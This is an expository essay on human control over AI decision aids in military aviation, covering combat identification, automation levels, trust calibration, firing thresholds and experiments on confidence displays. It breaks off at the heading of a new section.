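# Human Authority over AI Decision Support in Military Aviation: Pilot Understanding, Confidence Displays and the Ability to Override

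## What the pilot decides, what the machine recommends and what control means

Military aircraft and air headquarters use decision support systems, software that classifies, predicts or recommends but lets a person accept or reject the output. In a fighter, such software may assign an identity to an aircraft the pilot cannot see. In a headquarters, it may rank targets or propose routes. Human authority over these systems means that a person can disregard the output when it is wrong and use it when it is right. This matters most for decisions that nobody can undo, such as releasing a weapon.

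For example, a fighter pilot on patrol has a contact on the display that is tens of miles away, too far to see. The software first marks it as unknown, then as hostile. The contact is closing, and the pilot has seconds to decide whether to shoot. Shooting by mistake may kill a friendly crew or the passengers of an airliner, but wrongly holding fire may get the pilot killed.

### Where the label comes from

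The label comes from sensor fusion, which merges data from several sensors and from other aircraft into one picture. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (2018) describes this process in the F-35, the American stealth fighter. The fusion software receives reports from the radar, the infrared cameras, the receivers that pick up other parties' transmissions, and the data links. It determines whether each report belongs to an object already on file or to a new one. It then updates the object's position, velocity, identity, and status under the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when crews may use force. The identity estimate covers affiliation, class and type of aircraft, and includes a confidence level. About once a second, the software checks whether each object's track is accurate and complete enough. If not, it directs a sensor to collect the data it needs.

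Combat identification is the task of deciding whether a detected aircraft, vehicle or person is friendly, hostile or neutral. The evidence can include a coded transponder reply, a radar signature, where the contact took off, whether it keeps to agreed safe routes, and what a ground controller reports. These clues differ in strength. A correct coded reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder can fail and airliners do not answer military codes.

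American aircrew use radio terms that distinguish a contact's identity from permission to fire on it. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a "bogey" is a contact of unknown identity. A "bandit" is a positively identified enemy, but the word gives no authority to engage. "Hostile" means an identified enemy that the rules of engagement also authorize crews to fire on. The manual warns crews not to confuse this meaning with "hostile" as a data-link identification, so the word on a pilot's screen may identify a contact without authorizing fire.

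Software can narrow that gap too. The F-35 has a rules-of-engagement assistant in which the pilot sets a rule and the software checks when the sensor findings and their confidence levels satisfy it. The pilot then makes part of the judgment before the contact appears, by deciding how much evidence will be enough.

Machine learning is now part of this chain. Lockheed Martin (2026), which builds the F-35, reported a test flight in Nevada in which a trained model resolved ambiguities among emitters (sources of radio and radar signals) and put an independent combat identification on the pilot's display. The company said no tactical AI model had done this in flight before. After the flight, engineers labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight. The company said the model shortened the pilot's decision time but published no error rate.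 Breaking Defense reported that Lockheed paid for the project itself (*Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts*, 2026).

The pilot has few ways to check such a label. F-35 pilots fight from beyond visual range, so they depend on software to turn sensor readings into icons. The fused track also goes to the fire control system that supports the weapons. If the software has attached one aircraft's emissions to another aircraft's position, the display and the weapon will both contain that error, so their agreement is not evidence that the label is correct.

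### After which point nothing can be recalled

The pilot can stop everything until weapon release, and the brevity code for this, "abort", applies only before that point. "Fox three" announces the launch of a missile with its own active radar. The missile is guided first by data from the fighter and later by its own radar, and "husky" and "pitbull" mark stages in that handover. After launch, "cease fire" stops further shooting, but missiles in flight continue to intercept. A separate emergency order, "hold fire", calls for the destruction of missiles in flight, which helps only if the missile can receive the command and enough time remains.

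Other decisions in flight also become irreversible at some point. A pilot cannot recall an unguided bomb after releasing it. An aircraft descending towards a ridge reaches a height from which no pull-up will clear it, whoever is flying. The pilot's objection can change the outcome only if it comes before that point, so a design that gives the pilot a better understanding of the situation three seconds too late does not help with that decision.

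### Gathering, interpreting, recommending and acting

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers consider how automated a system is in each of four functions, rather than as a whole. The functions are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can do much of one and little of another.

How much it does of each is a question of level. The usual scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Their original table ran to three pages. Later authors usually print a condensed version with ten steps:

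| Level | Division of work between person and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person |
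| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | The computer acts and takes no account of the person |

In the opening example, gathering sits high on this scale because the software steers the sensors without asking. Interpretation is also high because the pilot receives a finished identity. Recommendation is in the middle, since the word "hostile" suggests a shot without strictly proposing one. Only action is at the bottom, because the pilot still pulls the trigger. A person can keep the final act and still have had almost no part in the reasoning behind it. The scale alone does not measure that involvement, because level 5 covers both a person who studies the evidence before approving and one who merely presses a button.

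Military writers more often speak of loops. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves, which engineers call management by consent and which corresponds to level 5. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time (management by exception, level 6). Teague's *How automation and AI can help warfighters in high stress situations*, a design company's account, describes a pilot on the loop as someone with enough visibility to veto an action that will otherwise go ahead, and notes that such automation has existed for many years. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the action. If a distracted or doubtful pilot does nothing, the shot is held up under the first arrangement but goes ahead under the second.

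### Trust, reliance and two opposite errors

A pilot who cannot inspect the machine's reasoning has to act partly on trust. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research from several disciplines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all keep trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a system but not use it because engaging it takes too long. A questionnaire on trust therefore does not show what a crew will do, and a crew may follow a system without trusting it.

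Researchers who study warnings divide the behaviour further into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the machine gives a signal, as when a pilot breaks away because an alarm sounds. Reliance in this narrow sense means taking no action while the machine is silent, on the assumption that silence means safety. Lee and See use the term more broadly, for any dependence on automation.

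When either kind of behaviour goes wrong, it is called automation bias. An error of commission is following wrong advice, for example when a pilot fires at a contact marked hostile although its height, speed and course fit an airliner. An error of omission is failing to act because no alert came. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

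Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which a person rejects machine advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. A pilot who ignores every label after seeing a false one will eventually ignore a correct one. The fault also occurs outside aviation. Lee and See report that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

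One bad outcome is weak evidence of either fault. A person who sensibly follows a system that is right 95% of the time will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Whether this was poor judgment depends on what other information was available to them at the time.

Lee and See define trust calibration, which lies between the two errors, as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. For a decision about one contact, calibration has to be defined more narrowly, as the match between how far a person relies on the system and how reliable it is in that case. Two other concepts from Lee and See help here. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or mode, so that a pilot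 may trust the positions the system gives for contacts but doubt the identities it assigns them.

It is not enough for a pilot's average reliance on software to match the software's average reliability. Suppose software sorts contacts into friend and enemy and is right 90% of the time. A pilot who always accepts its label will also be right 90% of the time. A second pilot matches reliance to reliability by accepting 90% of the labels and reversing the other 10%, chosen at random. This pilot will be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Reversing labels improves accuracy only if most of the reversed labels were wrong, so the pilot needs some sign of which labels are wrong.

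### Control and the right to refuse

Meaningful human control, a term from the international debate on autonomous weapons, is one of two competing terms for the authority people should keep. It means that a person has the information, understanding, time and means to change the outcome, as well as the formal right to do so. This is a threshold that a given arrangement either meets or does not.

A directive that the U.S. Department of Defense updated in 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Judgment is a looser word than control. A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack, by choosing where to send a weapon and what it may attack, without being able to control the individual engagement. "Appropriate" also lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation. Supporters of the American wording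 can fairly reply that a fixed demand for control over every shot would not suit a defence against incoming missiles, where a human veto may come too late to help. But the same flexibility makes the wording vague. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that a Senate bill would write the phrase into law for the planning of attacks, but without detailing what the judgment should consist of. Related terms are also unsettled, and Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

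Under either phrase, the pilot in the example has the right to hold fire. But if the display shows a symbol without the evidence behind it, there is no time to ask a controller, and the label has been correct on every earlier flight, the pilot will shoot whenever the symbol changes. The result will be the same as if the software had fired. The right to refuse still lets the pilot catch gross errors, such as a hostile label on a wingman in plain view, and it keeps someone answerable for the shot. It is much less useful at long range, where the pilot has nothing to check the label against.

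Whether the right to override gives the pilot control depends largely on four influences, including interface design and communicated confidence. Sensor fusion gives a cleaner picture by turning many detections into one track, but it can hide a disagreement between two sensors that the pilot may need to see. A confidence display is any sign of how likely the system's current output is to be right, and the confidence is calibrated if outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Crews already pass such information by voice. The American code list includes the word "confidence", followed by a level.

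Predictable failure modes matter because a confidence figure can itself be wrong. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong and the conditions that cause it. Breaking Defense describes an ambiguity that could cause one, since an unfamiliar transmission may come from a new threat or from a well-known radar that has switched modes. A pilot who knew that the software confused the two would know when to doubt it. Retraining the software between flights may remove such a weakness, but it may also make the pilot's knowledge of the software out of date.

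The fourth influence is a usable override, an action by which a person rejects, stops or reverses what the automation recommends or does. The pilot with the hostile symbol can override by deciding not to fire, which requires no switch. When the machine will act by itself, the person must notice the coming action, find the control and use it before it is too late to stop the machine, perhaps while flying the aircraft by hand.

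## When disagreeing with the machine is right

Whether a pilot is right to hold fire on a contact marked hostile depends on how likely the label is to be true and how bad each mistake would be. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to weigh these factors. The numbers below are illustrative, but the same method works with other numbers.

### How much a hostile label tells the pilot

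Suppose software examines 1,000 contacts, of which 100 are hostile. It correctly labels 90% of the hostile contacts as hostile, but wrongly gives 5% of the others the same label. That makes 90 correct hostile labels and 45 false ones, so a hostile label is right two times in three. The software still classifies 945 of the 1,000 contacts correctly, so a pilot who knows only that it is 94.5% accurate will trust its hostile labels too much.

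There are many false flags because non-hostile contacts outnumber hostile ones nine to one. The label becomes less reliable as the share of contacts that are hostile, called the base rate, falls, even if the software stays the same. The label would be right 95% of the time if half of all contacts were hostile, but only 15% of the time if one in a hundred were, as might happen near a civil air route.

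People often overlook base rates, even in their own profession. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the example of a breast-cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet physicians have put the figure at 80%. The paper also reports an online experiment in which 46 people used software to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart. When the software was trained on data with too many dengue cases, participants became worse at judging when to rely on it, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The study was small and its participants were lay people, but aircraft identification software could have the same fault. A classifier trained mostly on enemy aircraft may flag too many contacts as hostile on a patrol where nearly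 all the traffic is civilian.

### How sure the pilot must be before firing

Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, and suppose that a wrongful kill is 20 times as bad as a missed enemy. Firing risks a wrongful kill, so its expected harm is 20(1 − p), while holding fire risks missing an enemy, so its expected harm is p. Firing is the better choice when 20(1 − p) is less than p, which means p is above 20/21, or about 95%.

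The label in the example gives only a 67% chance that the contact is hostile, which is too low to justify firing given the consequences of a mistake. The pilot should therefore hold fire, and can do so without thinking the software is wrong, since the contact is still probably hostile.

Any practice about when to fire implies a number for how bad a wrongful kill is compared with a missed enemy, though it is fair to object that nobody can say what that number should be. A pilot who fires at 67% confidence that the target is hostile is treating a wrongful kill as at most twice as bad as a missed enemy, even if nobody has said so. Commanders decide part of this weighting in the rules of engagement, and engineers decide another part when they choose how much evidence will trigger the word "hostile".

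A weapon system's operator and its designers may disagree about which is worse, attacking something that is not a target or missing something that is. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modelled a system whose operator can always override it. They found that a rational operator relies less on the software when its designers weighed these two mistakes differently, even if the software is better than the operator at telling targets from other objects. The operator can then be right to reject the software's advice without having any extra information about the object.

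### A second source and a repeated one

Evidence is easier to combine using odds. Before a contact is labelled, the odds that it is hostile are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A hostile contact is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a non-hostile one (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18, to 2 to 1.

A second hostile flag from a source of equal quality with independent errors multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 36 to 1. The probability that the contact is hostile is then about 97%, and the pilot may fire. Independent means that, whether or not the contact is hostile, an error by one source makes an error by the other no more likely. If the second flag comes from the same sensor, it repeats the first whether right or wrong, so the probability stays at 67%.

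| Evidence about the contact | Odds of hostile to not hostile | Probability that it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives no hostile label | 10 to 855 | 1% |
| Nothing known yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One hostile label | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The same sensor shown twice | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| A second source that repeats half of the false flags | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| A second, independent source | 36 to 1 | 97% |

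Many sources are neither fully independent nor fully dependent. The probability reaches 95% only if the second source repeats no more than 9% of the first one's false flags, so even modest dependence keeps it below the threshold. Dependence can also be hard to see from the cockpit. For example, two aircraft may show the same hostile symbol because one sent its track to the other.

The pilot can also be a second source of evidence, but a pilot who confirms a label after looking only at the fused display that produced it adds none. The record will then contain two judgments, the software's and the pilot's, based on the same sensor readings. If those readings are misleading, both judgments will be wrong for the same reason.

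People nevertheless tend to treat agreement as proof. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of a model that assessed both the photographs and the specifications. The model's combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Yet participants rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice when they could see that the assessments agreed, compared with 37.5% when they saw the combined advice alone. Seeing a disagreement made almost no difference. The rejection rates rest on only eight wrongly assessed cars in each group, and pricing cars is very different from air combat. Still, fusion software could mislead pilots in the same way by showing two outputs that agree because they share a cause.

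Douer and Meyer's model measures how much the person contributes to the decision to fire. It divides the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire after the software's classification is known by the uncertainty before it is known. If the operator always follows the classification, the result is 0. For a rational operator with independent information, it falls below 20% once the software's sensitivity, its ability to distinguish targets from other objects, is more than twice the operator's. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human matters. However, their measure doesn't show whether the human's influence is good, since an operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%.

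### Calibration and resolution

A confidence display is calibrated if P(label is right | display shows q) = q for every value q that it shows. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) illustrates miscalibration with an overconfident rain forecast that gives a 90% chance of rain on a set of days, when rain falls on only 70% of them.

Calibration alone is not enough to guide an individual decision. If a system's hostile labels are right 90% of the time and its display shows "90%" beside every one, the figure is calibrated, but the pilot cannot use it to tell the 90 correct labels in a hundred from the 10 false ones. A pilot with a firing threshold of 95% would hold fire every time.

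Suppose the display shows 99% beside 80 of 100 "enemy" labels and 54% beside the other 20, and both figures are accurate. The average is 90%, but the pilot can fire on the first group and hold fire on the second. If a wrongful kill is 20 times as bad as a missed enemy, firing on all 100 targets does as much harm as missing 200 enemies, compared with 90 for holding fire on all of them and about 27 for using the display.

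The second display adds resolution, which is the sum, over all the values shown, of w(o − m)². Here w is the share of cases with a given value, o is the share of those cases in which the label was right, and m is the share of all cases in which it was right. Resolution is zero for the display that always reads 90% and 0.032 for the second. The resolution of a pilot's trust, in Lee and See's sense, depends on the display's resolution, because a pilot with no other evidence cannot distinguish between labels that all carry the same figure.

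Forecasters often measure both qualities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), where lower is better. The score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus m(1 − m), where m is the overall share of labels that are right. The constant display scores 0.090 and the varied one 0.058, although neither has any calibration error. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that the same split applies to every strictly proper score, one under which a forecaster does best by stating an honest probability.

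This difference matters to anyone buying or testing such a display. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that correcting forecasts statistically after they are made can repair their calibration (which they call reliability) but cannot improve their resolution. If labels marked 90% prove right only 70% of the time, engineers can change the figure to 70%, but they need better information about the contacts to separate the right labels from the wrong ones.

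Calibration can also lapse when conditions change. A display calibrated where 10% of contacts were hostile will overstate the chance that a contact is hostile where only 1% are. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues warn that a system's reliability can change quickly in dynamic and uncertain settings while people's trust in it lags behind. Even an accurate figure helps only if people act on it, and in the experiments by Nizri and colleagues, calibration alone was not enough to bring decisions into line with the forecasts.

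### When overriding raises accuracy

Leaving costs aside for a moment, let a be the aid's accuracy, f the share of its good advice that the person rejects, and c the share of its bad advice that the person catches. If there are only two possible answers, the accuracy of person and aid together is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Overriding raises accuracy above that of the aid alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, where a is the share of the aid's advice that is right, c is the share of bad advice the pilot catches, and f is the share of good advice the pilot rejects. If the aid is right 90% of the time, c must be more than 9f. A pilot who rejects 5% of the good advice must then catch more than 45% of the bad advice to improve on the aid, and a pilot who rejects more than a ninth of the good advice cannot improve on it even by catching every error. If the aid is right 99% of the time, c must be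 more than 99f, so pilots have to be more selective about overriding a more accurate aid.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, prove that a person who cannot tell good advice from bad never does better than the aid on average. They also show that if an aid gets seven of ten cases right and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations at random, the person will beat the aid 18% of the time. A few stories of successful overrides are therefore weak evidence that a crew can recognise the aid's errors.

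In the car-price experiment, participants who saw only the combined advice followed 67.8% of the good advice and rejected 43.8% of the bad. That works out to 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for the model alone.

A fair test of overriding must measure both f and c. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that counting only the errors they catch rewards suspicion. A simulator exercise made up entirely of false labels would have this fault, because a pilot who rejected every label would get full marks.

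How much a person can add also depends on their ability relative to the aid's. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated this with signal detection theory. The theory measures sensitivity, or how well an observer separates signals from noise, as the distance between the average signal and the average noise in standard deviations. A person and an aid that each have a sensitivity of 1 can together reach about 1.3. If the aid has 2 and the person 1, together they reach at most 2.06, hardly more than the aid alone. Both figures are probably too favourable, because they assume that the person weighs the two sources perfectly and that the sources' information is uncorrelated. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones.

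When pilots have relevant information about a particular case that a decision aid lacks, they have a good argument that average accuracy does not settle that case. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) discusses this argument in medicine. An aid may give the correct diagnosis 87% of the time and an unaided doctor 74%. The doctor may have no way of knowing which of them is right about a particular patient, but with nothing else to go on, following the aid is the better bet.

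The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong answer leads to the right one, which may not be true when there are more than two possible answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected a wrong suggestion chose the right answer only 28.9% of the time. This limits the formula more when a pilot is identifying a contact than when the pilot is deciding whether to shoot. A pilot who rejects "hostile" must still choose between "friendly" and "neutral", but would hold fire in either case.

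### Holding fire against the label, and firing against it

If one kind of error does more harm than the other, the result changes, and the change depends on the direction of the override. In the original example, the software gives 135 hostile labels, 90 of them right and 45 wrong. A pilot who fires on all of them makes 45 wrongful kills, which count as 900 units of harm. Catching a share c of the false labels prevents 900c units, while rejecting a share f of the correct ones adds 90f. Overriding towards holding fire therefore reduces total harm whenever c is more than a tenth of f. If only accuracy mattered, c would have to be more than twice f. Even refusing every label would result in only 90 units of harm, compared with 900 for obeying every label.

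The software leaves 865 contacts unflagged, and 10 of them are hostile. A pilot who overrode it by firing on all ten would prevent 10 units of loss, but a single wrongful kill among the other 855 would add 20. Overriding the software to fire reduces the total loss only if the share of these hostile contacts that the pilot fires on is more than 1,710 times the share of harmless ones.

Meyer and Kuchar's formula for the best threshold expresses the same figures as strength of evidence. To justify firing on a flagged contact, the pilot's own independent evidence must be at least 10 times as likely to come from an enemy as from anything else. For an unflagged contact, it must be 1,710 times as likely. A doubtful radar return will not meet that standard, but a clear view of the contact launching a weapon might. A rule that only permits pilots to override the software treats these two acts alike,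 although firing on an unflagged contact requires far stronger evidence.

### When holding fire is also final

A pilot who holds fire can usually still fire later, but a kill can't be undone. This is one reason to treat failing to fire on an enemy as a less serious mistake than killing the wrong target. This reason doesn't apply when an incoming weapon is about to hit, because the crew will not get another chance to stop it.

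In general, a crew should fire when the probability that a contact is hostile exceeds L/(L + M), where L is the harm from firing wrongly and M is the harm from wrongly holding fire. Suppose a crew is defending against missiles, and letting a real one through is ten times as bad as shooting at a harmless object. The threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. If 10% of such contacts are real missiles, the crew should fire even before the software has classified the contact. With the same error rates as before, a hostile label only confirms that decision. The software is most useful when it gives no hostile label, because this lowers the probability to 1% and justifies holding fire.

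Danger to the crew raises M, but it does not reduce L or make the contact more likely to be hostile. If the contact might be an airliner, both mistakes could kill hundreds of people. When M and L are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the decision depends on the crew's estimate of what share of contacts on that course are really attacking.

### Time to check

Checking flagged contacts against a second source can greatly reduce harm. A pilot who holds fire on all 135 flagged contacts misses the 90 enemies among them. With a second, independent source of equal quality, the pilot would fire on 81 enemies and about two harmless contacts, and miss nine enemies. The total harm falls from 90 units to 54. But if the delay lets more than 36 of those 81 enemies escape, the check does more harm than good.

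An override that depends on new evidence is useful only if the pilot can check, decide and act in the time left. If the two aircraft are closing at 600 metres per second and the contact is 18 kilometres from the point where the pilot must decide, the pilot has 30 seconds. Checking with a controller is useful if the answer takes 20 seconds and the pilot needs five more to act, but an answer that takes 40 seconds comes too late to affect the decision. The pilot can still hold fire without checking because 67% is not enough, but this requires knowing beforehand roughly how reliable the label is and how sure one has to be.

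The information a display gives pilots for checking advice therefore matters, as well as how quickly it appears. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their displays failed to expose errors because the displays described how the model reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. A pilot in a hurry likewise gains more from a fact about the contact, such as its climb rate or a missing transponder reply, than from an explanation of the software's reasoning.

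Time pressure also affects the choice between management by consent, where the system acts only if the operator approves, and management by exception, where it acts unless the operator objects. In Douer and Meyer's model, which ignores time, the operator's share in the outcome is the same under both. But if time may run out during a check, the safer arrangement is the one whose default does less harm. That is consent when the system gives a 67% label and a wrongful kill is 20 times as bad as a missed enemy, and exception for the missile defence described above.

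### What control requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, holds that the people overseeing a system must be able to detect the relevant cues and interpret them, and must know which interventions are available and what they are likely to do. The calculations make these requirements more specific for a decision to shoot:

- The pilot has evidence about this contact that is independent of the label, or a confidence display with enough resolution to separate strong labels from weak ones.
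- The pilot knows roughly how often such labels are right under the present conditions, including the present mix of traffic.
- Someone with the authority to do so has settled before the flight how sure the pilot must be, and has allowed for cases in which holding fire is itself final.
- The pilot can complete the check and the override in the time available.
- If the pilot does nothing, the system defaults to the action with the lower expected cost.

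A pilot can meet these conditions without being more accurate than the software overall. But if the first condition fails, meeting the others will not make up for it, because the pilot can only apply one policy to all hostile labels, such as holding fire on every one, and cannot tell which label is wrong.

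## Experiments on showing pilots how confident the system is

Decision theory can show how much a good confidence display helps a pilot who reads it correctly and acts on it, but experiments are needed to find out whether pilots do either. The best evidence from aviation comes from experiments on flying in icing conditions, where, as in combat identification, the crew often cannot see what the software has diagnosed.

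### Wrong advice about ice

Ice on the wing or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the tail, can cause a stall, in which the airflow breaks away and the surface loses most of its lift. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. A tailplane stall pitches the nose down, and the pilot recovers by pulling back on the controls and retracting the flaps. These recoveries are nearly opposite, and using the wrong one makes the stall worse.

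*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an American project to build a computer aid for this situation. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, used sensor readings to estimate how far ice was degrading the aircraft's performance and control. The researchers also surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots cannot always see the tailplane, especially at night. Only 6% of those sent the survey replied, so the 93% figure may not be typical.

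In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, working on this project, published an experiment with 27 commercial pilots. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

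Correct information helped pilots with either display. When the information was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Bragg and colleagues report stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with correct information and 89% with wrong information, but do not say whether these figures cover one display or both. If the rates held for every icing approach, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall on 39% of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than pilots with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one.

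Commands probably did more harm because they gave pilots no diagnosis to check. The simulator reproduced the physical symptoms of icing, such as shaking in the airframe or in the controls, so a pilot who read "tailplane ice" could compare that diagnosis with the shaking and might notice a mismatch. A pilot told only to pull back would first have to work out a diagnosis, which would take time that the command was meant to save.

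Bragg and colleagues suggest that commands may still be better when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would have very serious consequences or the pilot has more time. By that reasoning, a warning of an incoming missile should command a manoeuvre, while a display of an unidentified contact should describe the contact and leave the decision to shoot to the pilot.

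### Confidence that changes during the flight

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 70% of the time does not know which 30% of its advice to reject. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display meant to help with this, using a similar neural-network icing aid and two groups of 15 instructor pilots. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continually updated information about the system's confidence in its own performance. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, for a total of 840.

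Pilots who were shown updates of the system's confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. The difference in stalls matters most because it shows that the display changed what happened to the aircraft as well as what pilots thought of the system.

The experiment compared two ways of informing pilots about an aid, so it does not show that either group did better than pilots flying without one. It also had only 30 pilots, and 28 approaches by one pilot are weaker evidence about pilots in general than one approach each by 28 pilots. If the displayed confidence had stayed high when the aid was wrong, the display might have had the opposite effect.

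The result is also difficult to apply to weapons. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft getting worse and try something else. Part of the benefit may have come from such corrections, since confidence information gives the pilot a reason to doubt the first diagnosis. A pilot who has launched a missile at an airliner has no similar chance to correct the mistake, so the display has to improve the first response. The experiment's published summary does not separate better first responses from better corrections.

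### Displays for identifying friend and enemy

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a combat identification aid for soldiers on the ground. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown".

They measured reliance through response bias, a term from signal detection theory for a person's tendency to favor one answer over the other when the evidence is unclear. The theory also gives the best bias for an aid of known reliability. If 80% of "unknown" contacts are enemies and both mistakes are equally bad, the soldier should hold fire only when what they see is more than four times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. If 67% are enemies, it need only be more than twice as likely. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it better than those who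 had to learn it from experience. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then studied how to show reliability on the identification display itself, so that soldiers would not have to remember it. Neither experiment tested pilots.

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) used a task closer to cockpit work, though its 41 participants were students. Each student saw a simulated radar image for one second and then an aid's confidence that the image contained an enemy target, shown as a number and a coloured bar. The confidence was calibrated, so 75% of the images marked 75% contained a target, and likewise for 50% and 25%. The table gives the results for the clearer images. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

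| Confidence shown | "Target" answers per 24 images | Share of empty images called targets | Empty images called targets, per 24 images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.2 | 26% | 4.7 | 70% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 40% | 4.8 | 62% |
| 75% | 18.4 | 63% | 3.8 | 70% |

The students answered "target" about as often as the aid's confidence implied. Spain and Bliss welcomed this as calibration, but regarded the rise in false alarms, from 26% to 63% of empty images, as a drawback that resembled automation bias. A rational observer would also show some of this rise, because someone who knows that targets are common needs less evidence to report one. The number of false alarms per 24 images did not rise, because fewer images were empty when the aid's confidence was high.

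At 75% confidence, students would have been right 75% of the time if they had always answered "target", and at 25% they would have done equally well by always answering "no target". They were right only 70% of the time in both cases, so their glimpse of the image made them slightly less accurate than the display alone would have. The glimpse did help at 50%, where the display gave no help, so they would have done better to rely on their own eyes there and follow the display at the other two levels.

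The aid's reputation also affected students' answers. When images were blurred and the aid displayed 75% confidence, students who believed the system was advanced answered "target" 20.3 times in 24, compared with 17.8 for students who believed it was obsolete, even though the confidence figures and the actual share of targets were the same. A manufacturer's description or a briefing can therefore affect how an operator interprets a confidence figure, particularly when the operator has little other information.

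Tove Helldin and colleagues had fighter pilots classify targets using three displays. The first gave text information about the object, the second added the software's suggested class, and the third also graphed the sensor values behind the suggestion, with their uncertain history. Pilots made the most correct classifications with the third display and trusted it most, but they reported a slightly higher workload with it. They also took longer with either display that included a suggestion than with text alone. Helldin's thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, found the same trade-off in several fields. Showing how a system reasons and performs can improve decisions and trust calibration, but may take more time and effort.

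The third display added evidence about the target as well as uncertainty, so its results don't show what a confidence figure alone would do. They do support giving pilots something to check the label against. Whether pilots would have the extra seconds would depend on how fast the contact was closing.

### Showing conflict between sensors

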